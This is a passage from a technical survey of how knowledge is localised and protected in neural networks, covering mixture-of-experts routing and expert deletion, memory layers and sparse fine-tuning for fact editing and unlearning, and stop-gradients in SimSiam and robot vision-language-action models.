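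They applied this to six models and nine groups of text, which covered chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, mostly in two formats, and compared the top 6.25 per cent of neurons for each group. Two samples from the same group shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, and samples from different groups shared 15 to 24 per cent. Between 13 and 23 per cent of the experts held 66 to 83 per cent of the neurons that were important to only one group.

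Knowledge of a subject is therefore far from evenly spread, but deleting whole experts would be a crude way to remove it. Even the experts richest in a group's own neurons also process other text, and they miss between a sixth and a third of those neurons. Only 28 to 40 per cent of a group's top neurons were exclusive to it in the first place. (This understates the separation between subjects, because a neuron important to medical text in both formats doesn't count as exclusive to either.)

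### Balancing, and how early routing settles

Part of this scattering comes from balancing the load within each small batch, which often contains only a few passages on the same subject.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, trained models with up to 43 billion parameters and compared balancing expert use within small batches with balancing it across the whole batch. When they balanced within small batches, the router used nearly the same experts for literature, code and mathematics, and no expert ran on more than 15 per cent of the tokens in any of the three. When they balanced across the whole batch, many experts ran on more than 20 per cent of the mathematics tokens. Several kinds of Chinese text shared the same frequently used experts, which hardly overlapped with the experts for code.

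The wider scope also improved prediction. A model with 3.4 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 7.20 when the researchers balanced over 512 passages, compared with 7.38 when they balanced over two. To test whether the gain came only from the more precise counts that larger samples give, they balanced over small samples of tokens drawn at random from the entire batch. Perplexity was 7.21, so the benefit came from the variety of the text.

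Qiu and colleagues then switched from narrow to wide balancing partway through training. Switching after a tenth of the training steps brought only about half of the improvement, and switching at the halfway point brought a third. They connect this with reports from the OpenMoE and OLMoE developers that routers settle on their choices early. A developer who wants experts to specialise by subject should therefore set the balancing rule at the start. Early choices aren't permanent, though, since switching from wide back to narrow balancing halfway through raised perplexity to 7.37 and cancelled nearly all the benefit.

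An expert's contents can also change while its routing looks stable. Zhou and colleagues compared successive checkpoints (saved versions) of three open model families. The ranking of experts by importance stayed comparatively stable during pretraining, while the ranking of neurons within them kept shifting. It became almost fixed in post-training, the stage that turns a trained model into a usable assistant.

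Wide balancing allows experts to specialise by subject but does not make them do so. Wang and colleagues still found groups of prepositions and names, rather than subjects, in the ordinary model, which did not use OLMoE's small-batch balancing.

### Frequent use is not the same as dependence

Most of these studies measure how often the router chooses an expert, or how active its neurons are. Neither measure predicts how deleting the expert would affect the model. An expert that runs on most medical text may be handling punctuation in long sentences, and if it does hold medical facts, other experts may hold them too. A developer can learn more by keeping only the experts used most on a subject, which shows whether they are sufficient for it, or by deleting them, which shows whether the model needs them.

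Wang and colleagues ran the first of these tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. For each subject, they kept the quarter of the experts that the router used most and discarded the rest. Their ordinary model's score fell by more than 10 percentage points, and by about 15 when they kept only an eighth of the experts. So the most-used experts were far from sufficient, even when chosen by a better method than counting the router's choices.

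The researchers also trained a model, EMO, to do better on this test. It has 127 routed experts per layer, one shared expert, and eight active experts per token. For each training document, the router averages its probabilities over all the tokens and picks a pool of the highest-scoring experts. It can route the document's tokens only to experts in that pool. Documents tend to stick to one subject, so related documents come to use similar pools without anyone labelling them. This rule conflicts with balancing the load on experts within small batches, so the researchers balanced it across many documents.

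EMO lost only about 1 point when run with a quarter of its experts and 3 points with an eighth. Its tokens grouped by subject, such as health, news reporting or US politics. The full model roughly matched the ordinary model, scoring 42.8 against 42.4 on MMLU, but was slightly worse on school mathematics, at 12.0 against 13.9.

Wang and colleagues suggest that an operator could disable experts for gambling or biomedical knowledge if these pose a risk. But their experiments keep a subject's experts rather than delete them. EMO's training also gives some reason to doubt that deleting them would remove all knowledge of the subject. The pool size is random, from 8 to all 127 experts, so a document could draw on more than half of them on average. Text on a subject therefore also trains experts outside the small set that is enough for that subject, and the shared expert and the attention heads learn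 from all the text.

Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Provably Effective Method for Pruning Experts in Fine-tuned Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, fine-tuned an image model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They then removed the 75 per cent of experts whose router weights had changed least in size. After further fine-tuning, accuracy was within 1 per cent of the full model's. They also proved, for a simplified network, that experts whose router weights changed little had not learned features relevant to the task. Most experts were thus dispensable for one narrow task, but this does not show that the remaining quarter held anything found nowhere else in the model.

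Pruning individual neurons in language models gives a similar result. Zhou and colleagues kept the 75 per cent of neurons that mattered most across their text groups, and six models retained 91 to 98 per cent of their original performance on average.

### Unlearning that the router can evade

Post-hoc unlearning can fail when a router can change which experts it selects. *SEUF* (2024) and related work attribute this to "expert selection shift". According to *SEUF*, existing unlearning methods tend to make routers send the data to be forgotten to experts other than those that hold the knowledge. The loss then indicates that unlearning has succeeded, although the original experts may still contain what they learned. *SEUF* calls this "fake unlearning".

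Unlearning can change which experts a router chooses even when the router is frozen. The router's choice depends on the vector it receives, and unlearning changes the experts in earlier layers that help produce that vector. The newly chosen experts, which never held the target knowledge, then receive unlearning updates too. *SEUF* identifies these updates as the main reason the model's general ability drops sharply.

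*GRIP* (2026) measures how much unlearning changes routing on the retain data. It divides the number of experts chosen both before and after unlearning by the total number of distinct experts chosen before or after. If a layer uses eight experts per token and six remain the same, ten distinct experts were chosen, so the score is 0.6.

*Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that forget data often activates a small set of experts disproportionately, while retain data may use the same experts much less. Unlearning usually includes training on retain data to protect general ability, but even when routing is correct, little of that protection reaches these experts. The paper's method gives more weight to retain tokens that do pass through them. The observation supports some concentration of knowledge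 by subject, but it is again a measure of how much the experts are used, not of what they hold.

### DEMix: one expert for each labelled domain

When text is labeled by subject, a developer can choose in advance which parameters each subject will train. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) replaced the MLP in every block with eight experts, one for each source of text, including court opinions, medical papers, computer science papers, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews. During training, a document's label selected the expert for all its tokens, so the legal expert never received gradients from medical papers. The researchers gave each domain an equal share of training, so they needed no balancing loss. All domains shared the attention heads and input embeddings, which learned from every document.

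At test time a text may have no label, or belong to several domains. The model can then mix its experts according to how well each has predicted the text so far:

weight of expert j = p(text so far | j) · p(j) / Σ_i p(text so far | i) · p(i)

Here p(j) is a prior estimate of how common domain j is, which the researchers usually took from a small sample of similar text. With 125 million parameters in use at a time, this method gave an average perplexity of 17.8 on the eight domains, compared with 19.9 for an ordinary model trained on equally balanced data. At 1.3 billion parameters, the advantage almost disappeared, with perplexities of 13.4 and 13.6.

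To drop a domain, an operator disables its expert, and the mixture relies on the other seven. Gururangan and colleagues tested this on the smaller model and compared the result with models that they had retrained from scratch without the domain. Higher perplexity on the removed domain means more complete removal:

| Domain | All experts | Its expert removed | Never trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
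| News sentences | 13.7 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| Computer science papers | 15.7 | 22.4 | 25.4 |
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Web pages | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
| News articles | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Reddit | 34.4 | 47.8 | 51.3 |
| Amazon reviews | 20.5 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| Average | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

Taking logarithms of these figures gives the share of the benefit of training on a domain, measured in loss, that disappeared with the expert. The share was about 91 per cent for court opinions but only 71 per cent for medical papers. Some of the remaining benefit presumably came from the shared attention heads, which had also learned from the medical papers. The comparison isn't exact, because the retrained models had an additional expert trained on old books in place of the missing domain.

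For web pages and news articles, removing the domain's expert left the model worse off than if it had never seen the domain. Co-adaptation could explain this, since the attention heads had learned to work with the removed expert. High perplexity after deletion can therefore reflect damage as well as lost knowledge, and the researchers did not run a relearning test to separate the two. They state that removal doesn't guarantee forgetting, because the shared parameters learned from every domain.

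They also showed how to avoid that problem for new domains by copying the closest expert and training only the copy, with everything else frozen. The method was meant to keep the model from forgetting its earlier domains, but deleting the copy also restores the earlier model exactly.

### FlexOlmo: experts trained by separate data owners

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built FlexOlmo on this principle so that organisations could contribute to a model without handing over their data, and could withdraw later. They first trained an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public text. Each data owner then gets a copy and adds a second expert to every block, initially identical to the public MLP. The owner trains this expert on private data while the public expert and the attention heads stay frozen.

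The frozen public model gives all the owners a common reference point, so their separately trained experts can work together. In a smaller version with four experts, leaving out this coordinated training reduced the average benchmark score from 46.7 to 38.8.

The router needs separate parts as well. Each expert has its own row in the router's matrix, which its owner trains along with it. The row starts as the average of vectors that represent the owner's documents. Because the owner can compare the new expert only with the public one, the researchers add a negative bias b_i, and the expert qualifies for a token x only if

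r_i · x + b_i > r_pub · x

where r_i and r_pub are the rows for the new and the public expert. This makes each expert claim only text that clearly suits it, which matters once it has to compete with the other owners' experts. Merging them requires no joint training, though an optional step adjusts the router on public text that resembles the private data.

The researchers simulated seven data owners, each with one kind of data: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics or Reddit. The merged model had 37 billion parameters and averaged 52.4 over 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best earlier method of combining separately trained models. A four-expert version scored 47.8. A standard mixture trained on all the data together scored 51.5 with twice as much computation and 46.3 with the same amount.

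To withdraw a data set, an operator deletes its expert and the matching router row. The attention heads, the public expert and the other owners' experts were never updated on the private text, so they learned nothing from it directly. DEMix could not remove its original domains this completely. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, performance fell on news writing and hardly changed on other tasks.

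An expert can still reveal some of its training data while it is part of the model. The researchers prompted the model with the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics set and counted how many it could complete almost word for word. The rate was 0.7 per cent with the mathematics expert included, 1.6 per cent for a separate model trained on that set, and 0.1 per cent for the public model, which was not trained on it.

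The guarantee covers a data set, not the abilities that the data supports. The public training text excluded documents that a classifier identified as news, yet the public model already scored 76.0 out of 100 for news writing, and the full merged model scored 80.7. In mathematics, the public model scored 8.2 and the merged model 48.5. Deleting an expert can therefore remove most of the model's skill in mathematics but little of its skill in news writing, much of which the model had already learned from the public text.

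## Memory layers, where each input changes a few stored entries

Deleting an expert removes a whole data set's contribution at once. A memory layer divides a model much more finely than experts do. It replaces the MLP in one or more blocks with a table of up to millions of entries, each consisting of a key and a value, both trainable vectors. The layer turns a token's vector into a query, finds the few keys that match it best, and outputs a weighted average of their values. Values that a token doesn't read get no gradient from it, as with unchosen experts.

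### Finding a few entries among a million

Comparing every query with every key would be too slow for a large table. Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019), in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, solved this by building each key from two halves. Suppose a table has 16 entries and each token reads two. The layer stores two lists of four half-keys, and each pairing of a half-key from the first list with one from the second is the key of one entry. The layer splits the query in half too, and scores each half against its own list. An entry's score is the sum of its two half-scores, which are in brackets here:

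| | Second half 1 (0.4) | Second half 2 (1.5) | Second half 3 (0.1) | Second half 4 (1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half 1 (2.0) | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| First half 2 (0.5) | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| First half 3 (1.2) | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| First half 4 (−0.3) | 0.1 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.7 |

The layer finds the top two entries without computing the full grid. It keeps the two best half-keys from each list, adds their scores in all four pairings (3.5, 3.0, 2.7 and 2.2) and reads the entries with the two highest totals. This shortcut can't miss a better entry. If an entry's first half ranks third or lower, the two better first halves, paired with the same second half, both score higher.

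The saving is small with 16 entries but large with 1,048,576, which need only two lists of 1,024 half-keys. If each token reads 32 entries, the search takes 2,048 half-length comparisons and 1,024 additions instead of more than a million full comparisons. Lample and colleagues ran four such searches per token, each with its own query and half-keys but over the same values, so a token reads at most 128 values, about 0.01 per cent of a table this size. Their 12-layer model with one memory layer ran about twice as fast as a 24-layer model without one and reached a perplexity of 15.6, against 16.0 for the larger model.

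In the example, the scores of 3.5 and 3.0 become weights of 0.62 and 0.38, which scale the gradients of the two values as a router's weights scale those of its experts. The keys are less separate than the values because each half-key belongs to four entries here and to 1,024 in the large table. A text that changes one half-key therefore alters the scores of all those entries. The entries used for a given sentence can also change as earlier layers learn, as a router's choices can.

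### Larger tables, and tables indexed by phrases

Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, expanded such tables to 128 billion parameters and had three blocks share one table. A model with 1.3 billion parameters correctly answered 7.8 per cent of the factual questions in NaturalQuestions without a table, 13.7 per cent with a table of a million entries, and 20.8 per cent with 64 million entries. A mixture-of-experts model with about as many parameters as the million-entry version answered 8.1 per cent, but the team trained it with expert-choice routing and tested it with one expert per token, and this mismatch may have lowered its score.

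Replacing more MLPs with memory layers lowered the loss only up to a point, and with six memory layers the loss rose back to the level of a single one. Most blocks therefore keep an ordinary MLP, which learns from every token and can also store facts. Berges and colleagues acknowledge that they have only high-level evidence that memory layers make models more factual.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced DeepSeek's Engram, which has no learned keys. The last two tokens, and the last three, determine which entries the model reads. For each of these short sequences, or n-grams, eight fixed formulas (hash functions) each pick a row in a separate table. Two phrases may land on the same row in one table, but they are unlikely to do so in all eight. The model joins the rows into one vector and multiplies it by a gate between 0 and 1, which depends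 on how well the vector fits the context. When the gate is close to 0, the rows contribute almost nothing to the output and training barely changes them.

Cheng and colleagues compared models with 27 billion parameters and found that moving about a quarter of the inactive parameters from experts to Engram raised the MMLU exam score from 57.4 to 60.4. The design has since appeared in released models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model of the same name with 196 billion Engram parameters, and *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) describes a similar layer in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

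The text alone determines the address, so a developer can work out in advance which rows the model will read for a given phrase. This is impossible with a learned router. But the rows are tied to phrases rather than facts, so the model can read different rows when the same fact is worded differently.

### Teaching a model a thousand facts

When a trained model learns something new, the updates often damage what it knew before. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether changing only a few memory entries would prevent this. The researchers took a model with 1.3 billion parameters and replaced the MLP in the twelfth of its 22 blocks with a table of a million entries. The model read up to 128 of these entries for each token.

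Training every entry that a batch reads would change too much, because some entries do general work such as predicting syntax. The researchers therefore looked for entries that the new text used heavily and ordinary text seldom used. They borrowed a formula, TF-IDF, that search engines use to find a document's distinctive words:

score of entry i = c(i) / Σ_j c(j) · log((|B| + 1) / (n(i) + 1))

Here c(i) is the number of times the batch reads entry i, B is a set of 1,000 background batches of ordinary web text, and n(i) is the number of those batches that read the entry. An entry that accounts for 0.1 per cent of the batch's reads and is read in nine background batches scores 0.001 · log(1001/10), or 0.0046. An entry that is read in all 1,000 background batches scores zero, however often the batch reads it.

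For each batch, the researchers trained the values of the 500 highest-scoring entries and froze everything else, using a stop-gradient for the rest of the table.

They took 1,000 questions from the quiz collection TriviaQA and rewrote them as statements, for example that the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* was called Vienna. The model learned one fact at a time, from a batch of 64 paraphrases. For comparison, the researchers taught the same facts by full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights of an ordinary model, and with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze the original weights and add a small trainable correction to each weight matrix. They then measured how far the score on NaturalQuestions, which they had not trained on, had dropped:

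| Method | Drop in NaturalQuestions score |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% |
| Low-rank adapters | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the other two. In a second experiment, the model read 1,824 passages from the Wikipedia articles used as sources for 100 factual questions, and the sparse method could train 10,000 entries per batch. All three methods learned about equally well, and the sparse method again forgot much less.

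A memory layer alone was not enough for this result, as full fine-tuning of the memory model still caused severe forgetting. Training all the entries that a batch read taught the facts equally well but damaged other knowledge more. Choosing the 500 entries by raw counts, without the background correction, also did more damage.

The optimiser contributed too. The figures for full fine-tuning and LoRA come from runs with AdamW, while the sparse method used plain gradient descent, which has no momentum or weight decay to move entries outside the current selection. When Lin and colleagues used AdamW for all three methods, the sparse one still forgot less, though the gap narrowed. With plain gradient descent, the other two forgot less but also learned less.

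### What the low forgetting shows about storage

In this experiment, the new facts must be in the trained entries, because nothing else in the model could change. The small drop on NaturalQuestions shows that the older knowledge depended little on those entries, but not where that knowledge was stored.

Entries don't correspond one-to-one with facts either. For each fact, Lin and colleagues counted the entries that the model read for every paraphrase of the fact and for the question about it, and typically found 100 to 500. The model could often learn the answer with far fewer trainable entries. For the question about the cat in *Rising Damp*, all the wordings shared 169 entries, but training 25 per batch was enough. For the first American-born winner of golf's British Open, the figures were 193 and 100.

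*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) suggests a similar protective effect in pretraining. Its more specialised memory blocks are active less often and on more similar texts, so common knowledge is less likely to overwrite the rare facts in them.

The advantage was less clear when researchers added memory layers to a finished model. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, added three to a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, keeping its MLPs. They first trained the new layers on general conversations, then trained 512 values per layer and batch on medical exam questions:

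| Method | Medical questions (learning) | TriviaQA (retention) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text (retention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Sparse memory | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| Low-rank adapters | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

The sparse method again forgot least, but it gained only about half as much as the other two. Some of its stability may reflect that it learned less. The result in the table uses a ranking formula other than TF-IDF. With TF-IDF, the same design gained just 0.2 points. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same group, found that the better formula depended on which questions the model was learning.

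### Can deleting an entry remove a fact?

Lin and colleagues did not try to undo their training, either as a whole or for a single fact. Resetting the trained entries to their old values would easily undo all of it and restore the old model exactly. Removing a single fact would be harder. At 500 entries per fact, a thousand facts could change up to half the table, and some entries would probably be used for several facts. Setting an entry to zero would also erase whatever it held before the training.

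Cheng and colleagues ran a much coarser test by switching off Engram's entire output in a trained model. The model kept only 29 to 44 per cent of its original performance on factual benchmarks, but 81 to 93 per cent on reading comprehension. They conclude that Engram is the model's main store of factual knowledge. The high reading scores make it unlikely that general damage to the model caused the factual losses.

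Turning Engram off may instead block access to facts stored elsewhere in the model. Engram's gates open most at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great", and the researchers' analysis suggests that the early layers do less of the work of recognising such names when Engram is on. Without it, the model may fail to identify the person in a question even if later layers still hold the answer. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that turning Engram off creates a mismatch with training, when it was always on. A relearning test with Engram off would help to show whether the model lost the facts or only access to them, but they report none.

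*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) came closest to deleting single facts. It replaced facts with invented alternatives in LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has a similar n-gram table, by changing only the entries the model reads at the end of the subject's name. After 2,000 edits, the model gave the new answer to 99.5 per cent of the edited prompts and 97.0 per cent of unseen paraphrases.

They then disabled the changes belonging to one fact at a time. Success fell almost as far as when they disabled every change in the table, and on average the model preferred the original answer again. Disabling an equal number of changes belonging to other facts had no effect. This is good evidence that the new fact depended on its own entries. But the experiment reversed an addition and deleted nothing the model had learned in pretraining. The old answer came back, so the edit had overridden the old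 fact without erasing it.

An edit may also fail to carry over to paraphrases. When Cai and colleagues edited only the entries for the original wording, success on unseen paraphrases was 75.0 per cent. Adding four rewordings of each fact raised it to 97.0 per cent. About 2 per cent of the unseen paraphrases still reached none of the fact's changed entries, and these accounted for half of the remaining failures. Deletion could fail in the same way if an unusual wording led to entries that the developer had left in place. Because entries are shared, an edit can also cause errors on unrelated questions. More than 92 per cent of these new errors occurred where the model read a changed entry.

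No one appears to have tested whether deleting a few entries from a trained memory layer removes a fact learned in pretraining, or whether the attention heads and remaining MLPs also hold it. There is reason to expect they do, because they also received gradients from text about the fact. Several entries may also hold the same information. In *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026), whose model writes to its table while running, correct entries compensated for errors in others.

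Even finding the entries that changed most may not be enough to stop a model from reproducing memorised text. A language model's input embeddings are a lookup table with one vector per token. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that, in ordinary models, much of the learning of memorised passages could be traced to these vectors. Yet setting the most implicated embedding parameters to zero did not stop the models from reproducing the passages.

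Tests of this kind exist for models that keep facts in an external database. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, made 12,228 deletions, then questioned the model with retrieval switched off to see whether its parameters still held the deleted answers, and found that it rarely gave them. *Co-LMLM* (2026) reports that deleting entries from a similar external memory made a model forget chosen facts with no loss of general ability. Both models had learned to look facts up instead of storing them in their weights, whereas ordinary training of a memory layer lets the rest of the network learn the same facts.

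## Stop-gradients in image learning and robot control

Routers and memory layers send no gradient to parameters that the current input does not use, while a stop-gradient blocks gradients along a path that the network still uses to compute its output. SimSiam, a method for learning from images, and a family of robot-control models both have a stop-gradient at a fixed place in the network, where it acts the same way on every example.

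### SimSiam and the constant answer

Self-supervised learning trains a network on images without labels. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, made two randomly altered views of each photograph, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours. They then trained an encoder f, which turns an image into a vector, to give both views similar vectors. A small extra network h, the predictor, processes one side of each comparison. For views x1 and x2, let z1 = f(x1), z2 = f(x2), p1 = h(z1) and p2 = h(z2). With sg for the stop-gradient, the loss is

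D(p, z) = −(p · z) / (‖p‖ ‖z‖)

L = ½ D(p1, sg(z2)) + ½ D(p2, sg(z1))

D reaches its minimum of −1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so the lowest possible loss is −1. The encoder can reach this loss while ignoring the image. If f gives the same vector c for every photograph and h leaves c unchanged, every comparison is between c and itself. Researchers call this collapse. Contrastive methods prevent it by also pushing the vectors of different photographs apart, which SimSiam does not do.

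Both sides use the same encoder weights, so the stop-gradient doesn't keep any parameter from being trained. The encoder learns through p1 but not z2 in the first loss term, and through p2 but not z1 in the second.

Chen and He trained the encoder on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They then froze it and trained a linear classifier on its output. The classifier reached 67.7 per cent accuracy. When they removed only the stop-gradient, accuracy fell to 0.1 per cent, which is chance level. The loss had quickly dropped to −1, lower than with the stop-gradient, but the encoder's output no longer varied between images.

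A stop-gradient alone does not prevent collapse, since accuracy was also 0.1 per cent without the predictor. Without it, the first term of the loss supplies the gradient through z1 and the second the gradient through z2. Together they equal half the ordinary gradient of D(z1, z2), so the stop-gradient only halves each step. *Implicit Contrastive Representation Learning with Guided Stop-gradient* (2025) avoided collapse without a predictor by choosing which side to detach, although adding a predictor still gave higher accuracy.

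### Why the stop-gradient prevents collapse

Chen and He suggested that SimSiam alternates between two problems: training the encoder to match a fixed target vector for each image, and recomputing those targets with the improved encoder. The targets are constants while the encoder trains, so no gradient passes back through them. The researchers supported this suggestion by showing that the method worked as well or better when they kept the targets fixed for 10 or 100 steps at a time. They acknowledged that this account of what SimSiam may be optimising does not explain why it avoids collapse.

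Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, found an explanation for linear networks, and a version with single numbers shows the main idea. Let the encoder multiply its input by w and the predictor multiply by p, with the loss ½(p·w·x1 − w·x2)². The gradient of w is then

without the stop-gradient: w · (p·x1 − x2)²

with the stop-gradient on w·x2: w · p·x1 · (p·x1 − x2)

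The square in the first line is never negative, so training always pulls w towards zero, where both outputs are zero and match perfectly. The second line can have the opposite sign. Suppose that x1·x2 averages 1 and that the square of each view averages 1.25, because the random alterations add variation. At p = 0.5, the average gradient without the stop-gradient is 0.56w, so w shrinks. With the stop-gradient it is −0.19w, so w grows. Training also raises p towards 0.8, the value that best predicts one view from the other. At p = 0.8, the average gradient with the stop-gradient is zero, so w stays where it is. Without the stop-gradient it is still 0.45w, so w would keep shrinking.

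The collapsed solution still exists. With mild weight decay, whether the network collapses depends on where it starts, while strong weight decay makes collapse unavoidable. A faster-learning predictor makes collapse less likely, but if it learns too fast, the encoder hardly grows. Tian and colleagues also used their theory to calculate a predictor directly from the statistics of its inputs. They tested it in BYOL, a similar method that compares each view with the output of a slowly updated copy of the encoder. BYOL reached 72.4 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with the calculated predictor and 72.5 per cent with the usual trained one.

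In *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025) proved with fewer assumptions that linear networks always collapse if they simply minimise the original loss. They also proved that training with the stop-gradient does not, in general, minimise that loss or any other smooth function, which is possible because the updates no longer follow the slope of the loss. In their test on video, training did not appear to settle, although the encoder became more useful for a while.

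Collapse can also happen slowly. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, trained a network to match images of handwritten digits with learned vectors for the ten labels. Without a stop-gradient, accuracy rose and later fell as the label vectors drew together, even though the loss kept improving. With a stop-gradient, the vectors stayed apart and accuracy held. In their simplified model, collapse occurs because the network can't fit a small share of examples consistently, and pulling all the vectors together reduces the error on them. They warn that a long run may still occasionally collapse.

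*How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) instead examines the gradient's components and finds one that counteracts the outputs' drift towards a common average. This explanation is compatible with the linear theory, but neither guarantees that large nonlinear networks will avoid collapse.

### Keeping a robot's gradients out of a pretrained model

SimSiam starts from random weights. In robot control, researchers use a stop-gradient to protect knowledge that a model already has.

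A vision-language model takes in images and text and answers in text. Pretraining on web data teaches it about many objects and instructions, but generating tokens one by one is too slow and imprecise for moving a robot's joints. Developers therefore attach a smaller network, the action expert, which outputs movements directly. Its weights start out random, and its gradients can disrupt the pretrained model, or backbone. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg et al., 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, proposed blocking those gradients, a method called knowledge insulation.

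The language part of the backbone has 2 billion parameters, and the action expert has 300 million. The action expert produces every movement, so there is no router. It learns how to change a random sequence of 50 actions to bring it closer to a demonstrated sequence, a technique called flow matching. A few such changes turn the random sequence into a smooth motion.

The two networks interact only through attention. Attention works like the lookup in a memory layer, except that the keys and values come from other tokens. In each layer, the action expert compares its queries Q_a with the backbone's keys K_b and its own keys K_a, then averages the values V_b and V_a:

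weights = softmax(Q_a · [sg(K_b), K_a]ᵀ)

output = weights · [sg(V_b), V_a]

The backbone never reads from the action expert. *FineART* (2026) derives that the action loss therefore gives the backbone a gradient of exactly zero.

The backbone still has to learn which features matter for movement. Driess and colleagues therefore converted the demonstrated actions into a short series of discrete tokens with a method called FAST, and trained the backbone to predict these tokens as it would predict words. They also trained it on captions, questions about images, object locations and plans for robot tasks. An attention mask keeps the action tokens and the action expert from attending to each other, since each would reveal the actions the other is trained to predict. After training, only the action expert controls the robot.

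With the gradient blocked and none of this extra training, the backbone stayed completely frozen and the robot scored 0 per cent at folding shirts. Physical Intelligence's *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025) attributes the failure to features that had never been adapted to robot control.

The company's earlier model, π0, needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the full method to clear a table about as well. The full method also followed instructions better. When told to put a spoon in the dish container, π0 picked up a piece of trash instead. But π0 also lacks the action tokens and the image and text data, so these gains can't be attributed to the stop-gradient alone. A model trained only to predict action tokens learned about as quickly as the full method, which suggests that the tokens account for most of the faster learning. Training on both kinds of action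 adds about 20 per cent to the computation, but the faster learning saves far more than that.

A fairer control removes only the stop-gradient. When the robot had to open a drawer in an unfamiliar room and put objects inside, this control followed instructions less well and completed less of the task than the model with the stop-gradient (p = 0.049). It also did worse at folding shirts, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.083). Each model had only 10 attempts per task. On the table-clearing task, the control did well when trained for a single type of robot but completed less when trained for many. Training on image and text data also helped it follow instructions. The stop-gradient and the image and text data thus seem to protect some of the same knowledge, and the separate benefit of the stop-gradient is modest and uncertain.

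### Disagreement in 2026

Other developers have adopted knowledge insulation. *LabVLA* (2026), a model for laboratory robots, uses it because action gradients reportedly make the model worse at recognizing rare instruments and following instructions. The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the X Square Robot team, found that insulation lowered task performance. With action tokens, image and text data and an action expert in both versions, the robot completed an average of 57.0 per cent of five real tasks when the action gradients reached the backbone, and 31.9 per cent when a stop-gradient blocked them. Removing the stop-gradient partway through training gave 49.6 per cent. The action expert also fitted its training data less well with the stop-gradient, presumably because the backbone did not learn the features the expert needed.

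The models answered questions about images almost equally well, with the insulated one slightly ahead. Training on action tokens may harm this ability more, since in pilot runs it could substantially lower such scores, and a stop-gradient on the action expert does not prevent that. The finished Wall-OSS model, trained with the path open, scored 15.0 points lower than its original backbone on one general image question-answering test, but better on tests closer to robot work.

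Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, varied the stop-gradient and the action tokens independently. They tested driving models in simulated traffic and two kinds of robot model on simulated kitchen tasks, one of them a reconstruction of π0.5, Physical Intelligence's successor to π0. The scores are percentages of the route or task completed:

| Test and training order | Tokens, path blocked | Tokens, path open | No tokens, path blocked | No tokens, path open |
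|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, both parts together | 60.0 | 70.3 | 42.5 | 60.1 |
| Driving, backbone first | 64.8 | 64.6 | 55.5 | 58.7 |
| Driving, action expert first | 59.7 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Kitchen tasks, π0.5 reconstruction | 19.5 | 30.7 | 10.3 | 32.9 |
| Kitchen tasks, MolmoAct2 | 22.0 | 24.3 | 14.5 | 36.5 |

Without action tokens, blocking the path left the backbone with no direct signal about future movement and always lowered the score. With tokens, the effect depended on the order of training and almost vanished when the backbone trained first, as it did in the original π0.5. The stop-gradient also did not consistently improve the driving models' explanations of their actions. With tokens and one part trained first, the models with an open path caused more collisions, so completing more of the route did not always mean safer driving.

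These results weaken the case for insulation as a default, but they don't settle the dispute. Hancock and colleagues trained each version only once and tested none on physical robots. Their reconstruction of π0.5 learned mainly from 350 hours of robot data, while the original had more than 10,000 hours. They also did not measure how much general knowledge the backbones retained, although preserving that knowledge was the main reason for insulating them.

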